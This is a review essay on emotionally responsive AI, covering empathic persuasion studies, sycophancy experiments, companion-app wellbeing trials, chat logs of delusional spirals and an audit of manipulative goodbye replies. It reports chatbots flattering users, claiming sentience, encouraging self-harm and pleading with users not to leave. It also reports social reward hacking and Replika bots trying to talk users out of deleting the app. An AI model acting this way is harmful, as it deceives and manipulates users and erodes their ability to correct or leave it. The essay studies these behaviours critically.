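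The combination of traits made no significant difference to how people split the money. With about 180 people on each side of a comparison, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations but could have missed a smaller one. The versions differed in content as well as tone, since a grieving story and a statistic are different reasons to give. People also often misread the agents' traits. In a separate check, fewer than half of those who met a pessimistic, rational agent recognised it as rational.

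Pessimistic agents, told to dwell on loss and death, left people in a worse mood. People found them less trustworthy and less competent, yet tended to give them more. If that tendency is real, an emotional appeal can work even as people like and trust the agent less. For manipulation, this would be more troubling than a kind agent that people trust, because distrust would not protect them.

The same study found that people who trusted an agent more also gave it more. This is compatible with the more trusted version of the agent receiving less, because a pattern across individuals can differ from the pattern between versions. The results show that it would be misleading to infer an agent's persuasive power from the trust it inspires.

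### Persuasion without words

Animals can persuade people to do things without arguing. In *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents*, Sumi and Osawa (2026) used a mixed-reality headset to place a virtual dog, cat or horse in a real room. Sixteen students met all the animals, which tried to get them to throw away rubbish, put food in a dish or stop using a phone. In most versions, the animal looked sad or needy, approached the relevant object, and glanced between the student, the object and where it belonged. In the baseline version, a dog only barked.

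None of the 16 students fed the barking dog, while 50% to 62.5% fed each expressive animal. Only 18.8% realised the barking dog wanted food, compared with 56% to 100% for the others. Students reported little resistance or discomfort with any version.

Besides differing in emotion, the barking dog didn't walk to the dish or look at the food, so people may not have realised it was hungry. The phone task helps to separate these two differences because it had no destination to point to. The expressive animals could only look at the student, make a sound and show emotion, and they had no significant advantage over barking. With 16 people this is weak evidence, but it suggests that showing people what to do mattered more than looking sad.

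An earlier experiment that Sumi and Osawa describe compared the effects of different emotions in a virtual dog. When the dog looked sad or confused, people threw away rubbish because they thought it needed help. They thought a joyful dog wanted to play, and an angry one frightened them. Expressing emotion can therefore persuade people through a simple emotional appeal, by showing them what an agent needs and giving them a reason to help.

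Students who felt closer to cats or horses were more likely to do what those animals wanted, though familiarity made no significant difference for the expressive dog. Feeling close may have more influence when the message is harder to read.

### Asking at the right moment

Of the four routes, only timing a request to someone's mood requires the agent to detect emotion, since it can be warm, sound understanding or make a sad appeal to everyone alike. None of the persuasion experiments described here varied this timing. The pessimistic charity agents came closest to doing so, because they lowered people's mood before the request, but they did this through the message itself.

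A fair test would vary the timing of an offer and keep its wording fixed. Suppose a budgeting app offers its users a harmless savings plan. Half of them receive the offer when their messages suggest that they are worried about money, and the other half receive it at a randomly chosen time. If more people in the first group accept, and both groups receive the offer at similar hours and equally soon after payday, reading their mood has given the app some influence. Researchers should also ask a month later whether people regret accepting, since worried people may accept more often simply because they have more use for a savings plan.

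Such an experiment would also include people whom most persuasion research leaves out. The participants in these studies were mostly calm adults who were paid to discuss flood barriers, public policy or wildlife and had little need for an agent's comfort. The woman whose rent is due on Monday is in a different position, so a null result from Harborview is weak evidence of how she would respond. Most of the conversations were also single meetings between strangers, whereas a companion app can talk to someone every night and may gain influence by agreeing with them.

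### When customers resent sympathy

Empathy from chatbots sometimes backfires in customer service when people are upset, although an employee who says "I share your frustration" may calm a customer down. University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (2026) describes three experiments, published in MIS Quarterly, in which empathetic service chatbots could make customers react worse. One of the researchers, Dezhi Yin, said that a chatbot's empathy "can feel intrusive and undermine trust". The experiments included conversations with a live language model, so the reaction was not limited to scripted replies.

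This is direct evidence that an agent's empathy does not always build trust. The reason may partly be that "I share your frustration" is untrue when it comes from a machine. Customers who only want a refund may also dislike finding out that a company's software has been inferring their mood.

The effect of a chatbot's sympathy may also depend on what it sympathises about. *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service* proposes that sympathy for a bad experience with a product makes a chatbot seem warmer, while sympathy about the chatbot's own failure makes it seem less competent. Laboratory experiments gave suggestive support for both ideas. The distinction is sensible, since a customer doesn't need sympathy from the program that is causing the problem. Juquelier, Poncin and Hazée (2025), in *Empathic chatbots*, describe the evidence that artificial empathy improves customers' experience as mixed.

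These studies concern trust and satisfaction, not persuasion. An irritated customer might still accept a voucher instead of a refund, just as people gave to charity agents they trusted less. But companies that use sympathy to make a chatbot more liked and trusted, and therefore more persuasive, should expect this to fail in some of the situations where they are most likely to try it.

### Choosing a person

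People may also avoid an empathic agent even when they think highly of its replies. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Daryl Cameron and Joshua Wenger discuss experiments that they and their colleagues published in Communications Psychology. Participants rated empathic replies from AI as better than replies from people, and the AI's replies made them feel more heard, cared for and validated. But when given a choice, they generally preferred to receive empathy from a person. Wenger calls this the "AI empathy choice paradox". Frequent AI users were no more willing to choose it, although a minority did want its empathy.

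Skill does not explain the preference for human empathy, since the AI's replies usually scored higher than even those of trained crisis responders. People may prefer human empathy because it takes effort, which shows that the recipient matters, whereas a machine's empathy takes none. However, participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the people had, perhaps because they were judging it as if it were a person. Still, extra effort raised the ratings of human replies more than those of AI replies, so people may value effort more when they believe that someone really made it.

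The preference limits persuasion only if people know what they are talking to and have an alternative. In the political debates and the fundraising contest, the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not so far made them less persuasive. Wenger suggests that AI empathy may be most valuable when no person is available to give it, but someone in that situation would also have nobody else to ask about a loan.

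## What does sustained emotional support from an AI do to judgement and relationships?

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel usually give only their own side. If the model validates that account, they may become more certain they were right and less willing to apologise. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 language models validate users in this way, then tested how it affects people in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants.

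### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues were interested in models that affirm a user's actions and self-image, where there is often no correct answer to check against. They scored each model by its endorsement rate:

endorsement rate = affirming replies / (affirming replies + explicitly non-affirming replies)

On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time when given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had ruled that all of these posters did. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions that users described, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The formula leaves out the many replies that took no side. For general advice questions, the median model had only 885 scored replies to 3,027 questions.

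The main finding is that models affirmed users "49% more often" than people did. This appears to be a gap in percentage points, although it reads like a relative increase. On the general advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 higher. If the 48 is in percentage points, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions, more than twice the human rate.

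### What one conversation changes

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a dilemma where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model for eight turns. The table shows how much sycophancy changed the average answer on seven-point scales.

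| Outcome | Imagined dilemma (tone also varied) | Imagined dilemma (stated source also varied) | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm opinions about them, but participants in the live chat still felt about 25% more in the right with the sycophantic model and were about 10% less willing to make amends. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, and apologised or admitted fault in 75% of them after non-sycophantic advice but only 50% after sycophantic advice.

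Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may explain part of the effect. Suppose the woman with the loan application hides her job loss from her husband, who finds out and is furious. A sycophantic reply would tell her she was only protecting him. A better one might add that he could feel shut out, which would give her a reason to talk to him.

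The experiments had no neutral condition. The non-sycophantic replies disapproved of what the user had done, so sycophantic replies could have made people surer of themselves, criticism could have made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral condition hard to create. The preference for sycophantic replies is also less surprising when the alternative is criticism. Nobody had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants who felt more in the right may have been correct.

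*Effects of AI Companions' Sycophancy and Emotional Mimicry on Consumers' Continuance Intention* (2026) reports that less sycophantic companions gave users better social support, which made users more inclined to keep using them. This gives some reason to doubt that people always prefer flattery. Users may find a companion that supports them without flattery more attractive than one that simply disapproves.

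### Separating warm tone from agreement

The first of the imagined-dilemma experiments varied tone and agreement independently. Half of its 804 participants read warm, human-like replies, and the other half read neutral, machine-like ones. Within each style, some replies affirmed the user's actions and others criticised them.

Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict, whether or not the reply agreed with them. Sycophancy raised moral trust, meaning belief in the adviser's integrity, but by less when the reply was warm. The damage to judgement therefore came from the agreement. Making a flattering model sound colder would probably not protect its users, and a warm model could still disagree with them, for example by telling someone that she owes her sister an apology.

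In practice, warmth and agreement are harder to separate, because training a model to be warm can also make it more likely to agree with false beliefs. The experiment also used a single reply to an imagined problem, so it cannot show whether a warm manner makes people more receptive to agreement over many conversations.

In the other imagined-dilemma experiment, participants who were told that an AI had written the advice trusted it less, but sycophancy affected their judgement just as much. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often called sycophantic models "objective" or "fair".

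Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* quotes the social psychologist Anat Perry, who argues that hearing other people disagree with us is unpleasant but teaches us how to live with them. If she is right, a person who takes every quarrel to an agreeable chatbot could gradually lose that skill. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues cannot test this because they measured people's intentions after one interaction.

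### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In a longer trial, researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen).

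The differences between conditions were very small. With daily use held constant, people who heard the engaging voice ended up 0.03 points less lonely than text users on a four-point scale and 0.11 points less emotionally dependent on a five-point scale. The neutral voice gave similar results. People assigned personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own, but 0.06 points less dependent.

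These figures don't show that a more empathetic agent makes people less dependent. An automated classifier labelled 47% of ChatGPT's text messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one, so the text version's wording was the most empathetic. People also talked to the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, but typed to the text version for 4.4. Because the comparison holds daily use constant, it would miss any harm done by those extra minutes.

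The finding about heavy use drew more concern. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less, depended on it more and showed more signs of compulsive use. But the researchers didn't assign how long people talked beyond the five-minute minimum, so this is a correlation. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

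Across all conditions, people became slightly less lonely over the month but socialised slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI, which made the chatbot being tested.

### Changing the dose of relationship-seeking

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied an agent's social manner more precisely. They trained a steering vector that makes Llama-3.1-70B behave as if it wants a relationship with the user. The model jokes, expresses emotion, claims to have lived through things, gradually discloses more about itself and shows an interest in the user's life. They could then set the dose with one number:

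h′ = h + λv

Here h stands for the model's activations, v for the vector and λ for the dose. The five doses ranged from −1, which made the model cold and formal, to +1, which made it intensely social. At 0 the model behaved as usual.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss emotional and personal matters or UK politics, and gave some of the models access to earlier chats. The table compares the relationship-seeking doses (above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones (below 0). Most scales run from 0 to 100, and the two health outcomes are in standard deviations (SD).

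| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI is | +7.4 points |
| How helpful it is | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 points |
| Reliance on it for problems and advice | +2.7 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
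| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

In a four-week trial, talking to a relationship-seeking model made people more attached to it without improving their wellbeing. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on emotional health was narrow, from −0.05 to +0.05 SD, so a sizeable average effect in either direction over that period is very unlikely. People felt slightly better straight after talking to the model, but this benefit shrank over the month.

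Attachment and appeal peaked at a dose of +0.5, and people liked the most intense version less. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 existing models for the same behaviour. The median model released in 2025 scored the equivalent of a dose of about +0.28, between the unmodified Llama and the most appealing version.

Relationship-seeking is narrower than emotional support. An agent can recognise that someone is frightened and help her without inventing a childhood or implying that it will miss her. The trial doesn't show whether that kind of support would produce the same attachment.

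### Wanting it more while liking it less

Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking an experience from wanting to continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction a person can keep wanting something they no longer enjoy much.

The trial showed a mild version of this pattern. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations rose in every group, and faster at higher doses. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. People also felt less understood as the weeks went on.

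For 23% of participants, sadness at parting increased while liking fell. Kirk and colleagues call this a signal of "dependency formation" and estimate that relationship-seeking produced one extra case for every 23 people exposed to it, or one for every 11 when people also discussed emotional topics. The pattern is defined only by the direction of the two trends, so it can include people whose attachment was slight and is not a diagnosis of addiction.

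As a test of behaviour, the researchers let people spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in a separate study of 1,506 people who had used the AI only once, although the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two studies. Politeness is part of the explanation, since goodbyes were also fairly common with the coldest version. Of the people who said goodbye to that version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for any other version.

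On emotional reliance, the trial gives some evidence that the AI became harder to give up, but none that it displaced friends on average, since social health did not change. However, four weeks of short conversations gave little time for displacement, and none of these measures covers people's attachment after the trial.

People who discussed emotional matters also relied on the AI 8.6 points more than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew over the month. By the end, their emotional health was slightly worse than that of the politics group, by 0.06 SD. They were no worse off than people in the single-use study, but the politics group was better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations may have deprived people of a benefit without directly harming them. The study used a general-purpose model, so the result does not contradict the gains that patients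 made with a chatbot built for therapy.

### Asking students to imagine a companion

Gupta, Saxena and Kataria (2026), writing in Psychology & Marketing, report that in experiments with university students, emotional intelligence in a chatbot raised ratings of psychological wellbeing but lowered ratings of social wellbeing. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, the researchers suspected that the comfort users got from a chatbot might weaken their connections with other people.

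However, the students read imagined scenarios, as PsyPost notes in a second article, and the researchers measured only their short-term reactions. The ratings therefore show what students expect from such a chatbot, not whether anyone called friends less often after using one. Students may expect comfort because a chatbot has comforted them before, and isolation because they have read that chatbots cause it.

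The expectation could still affect behaviour, for example if someone who fears becoming isolated limits her use. But the trial by Kirk and colleagues is much better evidence about effects on people's lives, and it found neither the psychological gain nor the social loss. Its participants talked for only a few minutes a day, so heavier use could still produce a trade-off.

### Chat logs from people who came to harm

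Averages are a poor guide to the worst cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chats of 19 people who, by their own account or their family's, had suffered psychological harm from using a chatbot. Some cases came through a support group and others through journalists. One of the 19 people had died by suicide. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

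Moore and colleagues defined 28 behaviours, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had a language model label every message for them. By this count, users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages, for instance by telling a user that his idea could become valuable intellectual property.

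These percentages are shares of all messages, so people who wrote more have more influence on them. Suppose one user sends 9,000 messages, 20% of them delusional, and another sends 1,000, 60% of them delusional. The share across all messages is 24%, while the average across the two users is 40%. The share of users who have delusions is a separate figure, and in this sample it is 100% because the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of them.

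The logs are most useful for showing how such conversations develop. One user began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Moore and colleagues leave open whether romance kept people talking or was more common among people who were already absorbed.

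Users also expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of these cases, but discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in only 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven cases. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases, according to the paper's introduction and main chart. The text of the results section gives 17%, which looks like a confusion with the 16.7% of cases in which the chatbots discouraged violence.

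The labels are somewhat unreliable. The labelling model matched the human majority 77.9% of the time on a sample of 560 messages. People checked all 133 messages it flagged for violent thoughts and confirmed only 82. They did not check the other behaviours as thoroughly, so small differences between those percentages mean little.

### Why these logs give no rate of harm

To estimate how often chatbots harm people, researchers need to know how many people used them as well as how many were harmed. Moore and colleagues looked for people who had been harmed and found 19. That number would be the same whether such harm affects one user in a thousand or one in ten million, because it depends on who heard about the study and was willing to share their chats.

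We can't tell from this sample what caused the harm either. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, but sycophancy may be nearly as common in the chats of people who are fine. Cheng and colleagues found a great deal of it in replies to ordinary requests for advice. If everyone receives flattery, its presence in the harmed users' logs doesn't explain why they were harmed and others weren't. A comparison with equally heavy users who weren't harmed would show which behaviours are more common before a crisis. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their labels can't be used to distinguish delusional chats from others.

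The cases are still serious. They show that general-purpose chatbots have encouraged delusions and self-harm in real conversations, and a developer can regard that as a fault without knowing how often it happens.

### Loneliness as a cause of chatbot use

Lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot, so heavy users would probably be lonelier than average even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, loneliness at the start strongly predicted loneliness at the end. Heavy users were still lonelier after the researchers adjusted for starting loneliness, but that adjustment can't account for events during the month. If a man's partner leaves him in the second week, he may become lonelier and therefore spend more time with ChatGPT.

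It is also hard to separate cause from effect in surveys of companion users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, 2025) concludes that the link between companion use and wellbeing varies with how people use chatbots and with their social lives offline. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with limited social networks who seek emotional support from companions. But having few friends and needing support are themselves reasons for low wellbeing, and those who feel worst may be the most likely to turn to a companion, so this finding does not establish that companions are to blame, although the headline suggests it.

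In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to get closer to cause and effect with a quasi-experiment that used Reddit data to match companion users with similar people. Matching can remove differences that are visible in people's posts, but not a bereavement or breakup they never mentioned. According to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the researchers say the findings don't settle whether relying on AI for emotional support is beneficial or harmful.

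ICT&Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* mentions a South Korean study in which students used a social chatbot several times a week and became 15% less lonely over four weeks. Without a comparison group, this is weak evidence that the chatbot helped, because some of the students might have felt less lonely by then anyway.

Randomised trials deal with this problem best, because chance decides who gets which agent. Kirk and colleagues' results make it unlikely that a relationship-seeking style makes the average adult much lonelier within a month. But they randomly assigned people to different styles of AI, and Fang and colleagues had no group without AI, so neither trial shows how the same people would have fared without a chatbot.

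An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If 2% of participants got worse by half a standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would fall by only 0.01 SD, well within the margin of error in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The people in the harm logs could belong to a minority of about that size or a far smaller one. To find out, researchers would need records from many heavy users, including those who were not harmed, with measurements of their loneliness and mental health from before they began using the AI.

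## When does emotional responsiveness become manipulation?

Suppose a woman tells her companion app that she is going to bed, and it replies, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp took this reply from an audit of popular apps and tested its effect on people (*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, 2025). Most readers would probably call it manipulative, but explaining why is harder, because a caring reply might also ask someone to stay.

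### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Users often announce that they are leaving. They said goodbye in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of those with Flourish, a wellbeing app. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations. An app can therefore sometimes detect that a user is about to leave in time to reply.

For the audit, De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user of six apps, exchanging four messages with each app and then saying goodbye. They repeated this 200 times per app, and two of the researchers classified the replies. They found emotional manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, but in none from Flourish. Their headline average of 37.4% excludes Flourish; the average across all six apps is 31%.

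These figures do not show what the companies intended. The researchers chose popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and users may have written some of them to be possessive. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from training, from developers' instructions or from neither. Flourish shows, however, that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them to stay.

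In the main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie, said goodbye when the researchers told them to, and received one of six replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated their intention to stop using it. The table shows the results of both experiments and each tactic's share of the manipulative replies in the audit.

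| Reply to the goodbye | Share in audit (%) | Seconds in chat afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 15.9 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Curiosity hook ("I want to say one more thing") | 15.5 | 97.8 | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Restraint (grabs the user's arm) | 13.4 | 63.3 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Pressure to respond ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 19.8 | 55.1 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
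| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34.2 | 43.1 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Neediness ("I exist solely for you") | 21.1 | 41.7 | 0.93 | 70.0 |

A sixth tactic, carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye, made up 3.2% of the manipulative replies, and the experiments did not test it.

The paper's claim that these farewells increase engagement "by up to 14×" comes from the curiosity hook. The needy reply kept people only 26 seconds longer than the neutral one, and it did not seem to work through guilt. Participants rated their anger, curiosity, guilt and enjoyment on receiving the reply, and neither guilt nor enjoyment accounted for any of the extra engagement. Curiosity helped explain the hook's effect. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that angry people wrote short protests.

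The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In 75.4% of them the user repeated that they were leaving. Of those who answered the needy reply, 54.2% did so politely and 20.8% pushed back, including one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

Much of this "engagement" was therefore people saying goodbye again. The neutral reply closed the conversation, while each of the others gave people something to respond to. A harmless question such as "Same time tomorrow?" might also have drawn another message, but no group was asked one. The participants were also saying goodbye because they had been told to, not because they needed to leave.

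The hook is more worrying. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it needs hardly any relationship. People rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but it didn't increase their intention to quit the app, whereas the needy reply raised that intention by 24 points. Participants were guessing how they would react to an app they had never used, and someone attached to a companion might react differently. But if their guesses are roughly right, a company that tracked only cancellations would drop the needy reply and keep the hook.

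### Four tests of manipulation

One test is whether the influence gets around a person's reason. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) describes two ways this can happen, a distinction it attributes to Blumenthal-Barby. Influence can bypass reason by working outside a person's awareness, or counter it by triggering an emotion that she notices but that goes against her judgement. The needy reply counters reason, because the woman knows both that she feels guilty and that she ought to sleep.

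But arousing an emotion cannot be wrong in itself, since emotions often respond to good reasons. If a friend would really spend the night in tears, you would have a reason to stay for a few minutes, but the app will not cry, so the guilt has no basis in fact. On this reading of the test, a chatbot may make the woman with the payday loan more worried, as long as her worry is in proportion to the interest she would owe.

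Another test is whether the agent exploits a vulnerability. El-Sayed and colleagues quote Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The needy reply exploits politeness, a weakness almost everyone has. Loneliness would make the reply more effective, but the audit used new accounts or fresh conversations and only four exchanges, so the apps had little chance to detect it. An app that detected loneliness and pleaded only with lonely users would more clearly count as manipulative under this test. But the test is too broad on its own. A frightened patient's trust in her doctor also makes her easier to influence, and a doctor who relies on that trust to get her to take her medicine does nothing wrong.

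The definition also requires the influence to be hidden, but the woman can see that the app is pleading. She may not see the purpose of the plea, which could be commercial, since all the audited apps except Flourish sold premium features and three carried advertising. Klenk has argued that manipulation need not be covert. The needy reply supports his view, because people can recognise what a clingy partner is doing and still find it hard to leave. If manipulation had to be covert, an app could avoid the charge by pressuring users openly.

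Intention raises a similar problem, because a language model may not have intentions. El-Sayed and colleagues leave intention out of their definition. They call an output manipulative if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade that person's decision-making.

The remaining test is whether the influence depends at all on the person's interests. The needy reply would be the same if the woman were leaving to sleep, to feed a baby or to meet a friend. If she had mentioned saving up pills before saying goodbye, an app that replied, "Before you go, are you safe tonight?" would also delay her, arouse emotion and rely on her politeness, but it would do so for her benefit. Researchers could apply this test without knowing a machine's intentions by sending the same app many goodbyes with different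 reasons for leaving and checking whether its replies changed to suit the user.

Concern for someone's interests is also insufficient as a test, because a lie told for her own good would pass it. The needy reply is manipulative because it both gives the woman a false reason to stay and ignores whether staying is good for her. The curiosity hook also ignores whether staying is good for her, but it gives her a false reason to stay only if the app has nothing worth saying.

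### Judging the message, the relationship and the person

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, want developers to look for manipulation in how a system persuades. They distinguish outcome harms, which result from what a person ends up believing or doing, from process harms, which manipulation does to a person's autonomy regardless of the result. Outcomes are hard to predict. For example, an agent that persuades people to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. It is easier to identify a guilt appeal in the text than to predict its effect on a particular user.

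They rank six mechanisms by their risk of process harm:

- **Higher:** deception, and manipulative strategies such as guilt appeals, fearmongering and threats.
- **Intermediate:** seeming human, building trust and rapport, and altering how choices appear.
- **Lower:** personalisation.

The needy reply uses at least three of these features. It appeals to guilt, claims needs that the app does not have, and expresses emotional dependence on the user, which the ranking treats as a way of building rapport. A developer could search transcripts for such features without knowing what happened to the users. But this approach checks one message at a time, so it would miss emotional reliance that builds up over a year of replies that contain none of them.

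*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) examines how a long relationship with an AI system can change both what a person wants and how they judge what they get. Alignment research usually assumes that people's goals exist before they use a system and stay fixed while they use it. The paper defines "social reward hacking" as an AI's use of social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that earn short-term reward, such as a longer conversation or a higher rating, at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing.

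Kirk and colleagues compare this with a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. A companion trained to prolong conversations could similarly learn to plead, even if no one intended it. They also connect such pleading to corrigibility, the principle that people should be able to modify or shut down an AI system without it resisting. Replika chatbots, for example, have tried to talk users out of deleting the app.

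Three dilemmas follow, each tied to a basic psychological need. The first, tied to competence, is whether an agent should give a user what she wants now or challenge her for the sake of her future self. The second, tied to autonomy, is how her choices can remain her own when the agent helps to form them. The third, tied to the need to feel connected to others, is how large a part an AI companion should play in her life alongside other people.

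Kirk and colleagues don't resolve these dilemmas, but they suggest helping users notice "relational dynamics they would not reflectively endorse if made aware of them". This standard works well for the goodbye, because few people would approve of the needy reply if they knew the app had learned to send it because it lengthens sessions. The standard is harder to apply after a year of nightly conversations, because by then the relationship may have shaped what the user would endorse.

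*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) calls a system affectively unsafe if it meets two conditions. First, it represents, infers, optimises over or influences people's emotional states. Second, this interaction with emotion causes harm even under normal use. Nearly every chatbot meets the first condition, as does a system that recommends a sad film, so whether a system is classed as unsafe depends almost entirely on what counts as harm.

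Ifländer and colleagues count as harm any damage to a person's wellbeing, emotional autonomy, ability to manage her own feelings or ability to act as herself, whether or not she recognises it. They group these harms into three types. The first is bias, as when a system tends to read anger in one social group and sadness in another. The second is harm to relationships, which can also affect relatives who never used the system. The third is "affective self-alienation", in which a person's emotional responses gradually come to reflect the system's influence instead of her own history of caring about things.

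For example, a woman who used to look forward to her sister's calls might come to find them tiring because her AI companion never interrupts or needs anything, and the change would feel like her own. Ifländer and colleagues add that emotions direct attention, so she might also stop noticing what she had lost. They criticise socioaffective alignment because it covers how a system should serve users' wellbeing but not which emotional effects should be off limits.

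### Could anyone observe self-alienation?

Questionnaires cannot reveal harm that users do not notice. Ifländer and colleagues accept this and say that the field lacks suitable measures. The claim that users are being harmed could then become impossible to test, because complaints would count as evidence of harm and contentment could be taken as a sign that the harm may have gone deeper.

An experiment could at least show that shaping occurs. Researchers would record what participants cared about and how they reacted to everyday events, such as a friend cancelling dinner. They would then randomly assign each participant to one of two companions that differed in a single attitude. For example, one companion might treat a quiet weekend alone as a relief, while the other treated it as a missed chance to see people. If the two groups' reactions diverged over six months, each toward its own companion's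 attitude, the companions would have caused the change, even if nobody noticed it. Friends could report changes that the users missed.

Such a result would show that the companion influenced participants, but not that it alienated them from themselves. Therapy is also an outside influence on people's emotional responses, and someone who no longer fears buses because of it is not alienated from herself. After participants had spent some months without the companion, the researchers could show them their original answers, explain how the companion had worked, and ask whether they were glad of the change. Widespread regret would be good evidence of harm. If participants still approved of the change, it would be hard to justify calling them alienated.

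### Is expressed care a deception?

El-Sayed and colleagues hold that AI systems cannot have emotions or form bonds, so a system that seeks rapport always risks deceiving people into thinking it can. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) list deception among the basic harms of AI companionship. They suggest that one cause of harm is designing for "believability", or getting users to suspend their disbelief about a companion's feelings.

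This objection applies much more to "I need you" than to "That sounds frightening," which describes the user's situation and can be true whoever writes it. The needy reply uses a claim about the speaker as a reason for the user to stay. If that claim is false, it does more damage because the user may be about to act on it.

An agent that says "I care about you" can misrepresent its aims, whatever it feels. An agent whose objective gives weight to the user's relief could truthfully say that it is trying to help her, but a companion that its developer has optimised for session length could not, even if it turned out to have feelings. Since nobody can yet settle what such systems feel, it is more practical to ask whether they deceive users about their aims.

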